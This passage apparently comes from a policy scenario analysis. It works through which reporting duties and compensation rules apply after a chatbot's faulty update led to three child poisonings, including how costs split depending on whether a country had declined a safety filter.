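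None of the EU duties in the earlier table would require C to report the three poisonings. Nobody stole data or attacked the system, the chatbot is not high-risk, and the model is below the systemic-risk threshold. Medical-device rules might have applied if C had offered the chatbot for calculating doses. Under the hosts' own agreement, C must still report the poisonings to its regulator by hour 48.

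C's government compensates the three families first and then claims from the fund. The faulty update came from the steward, so the arbitrator may refund C's own fifth of the cost. If a child in E takes an overdose at hour 10, E and the fund share the cost in the usual way. If the overdose happens at hour 30, E pays the full cost, because by then it has declined a filter that would have blocked the answer.
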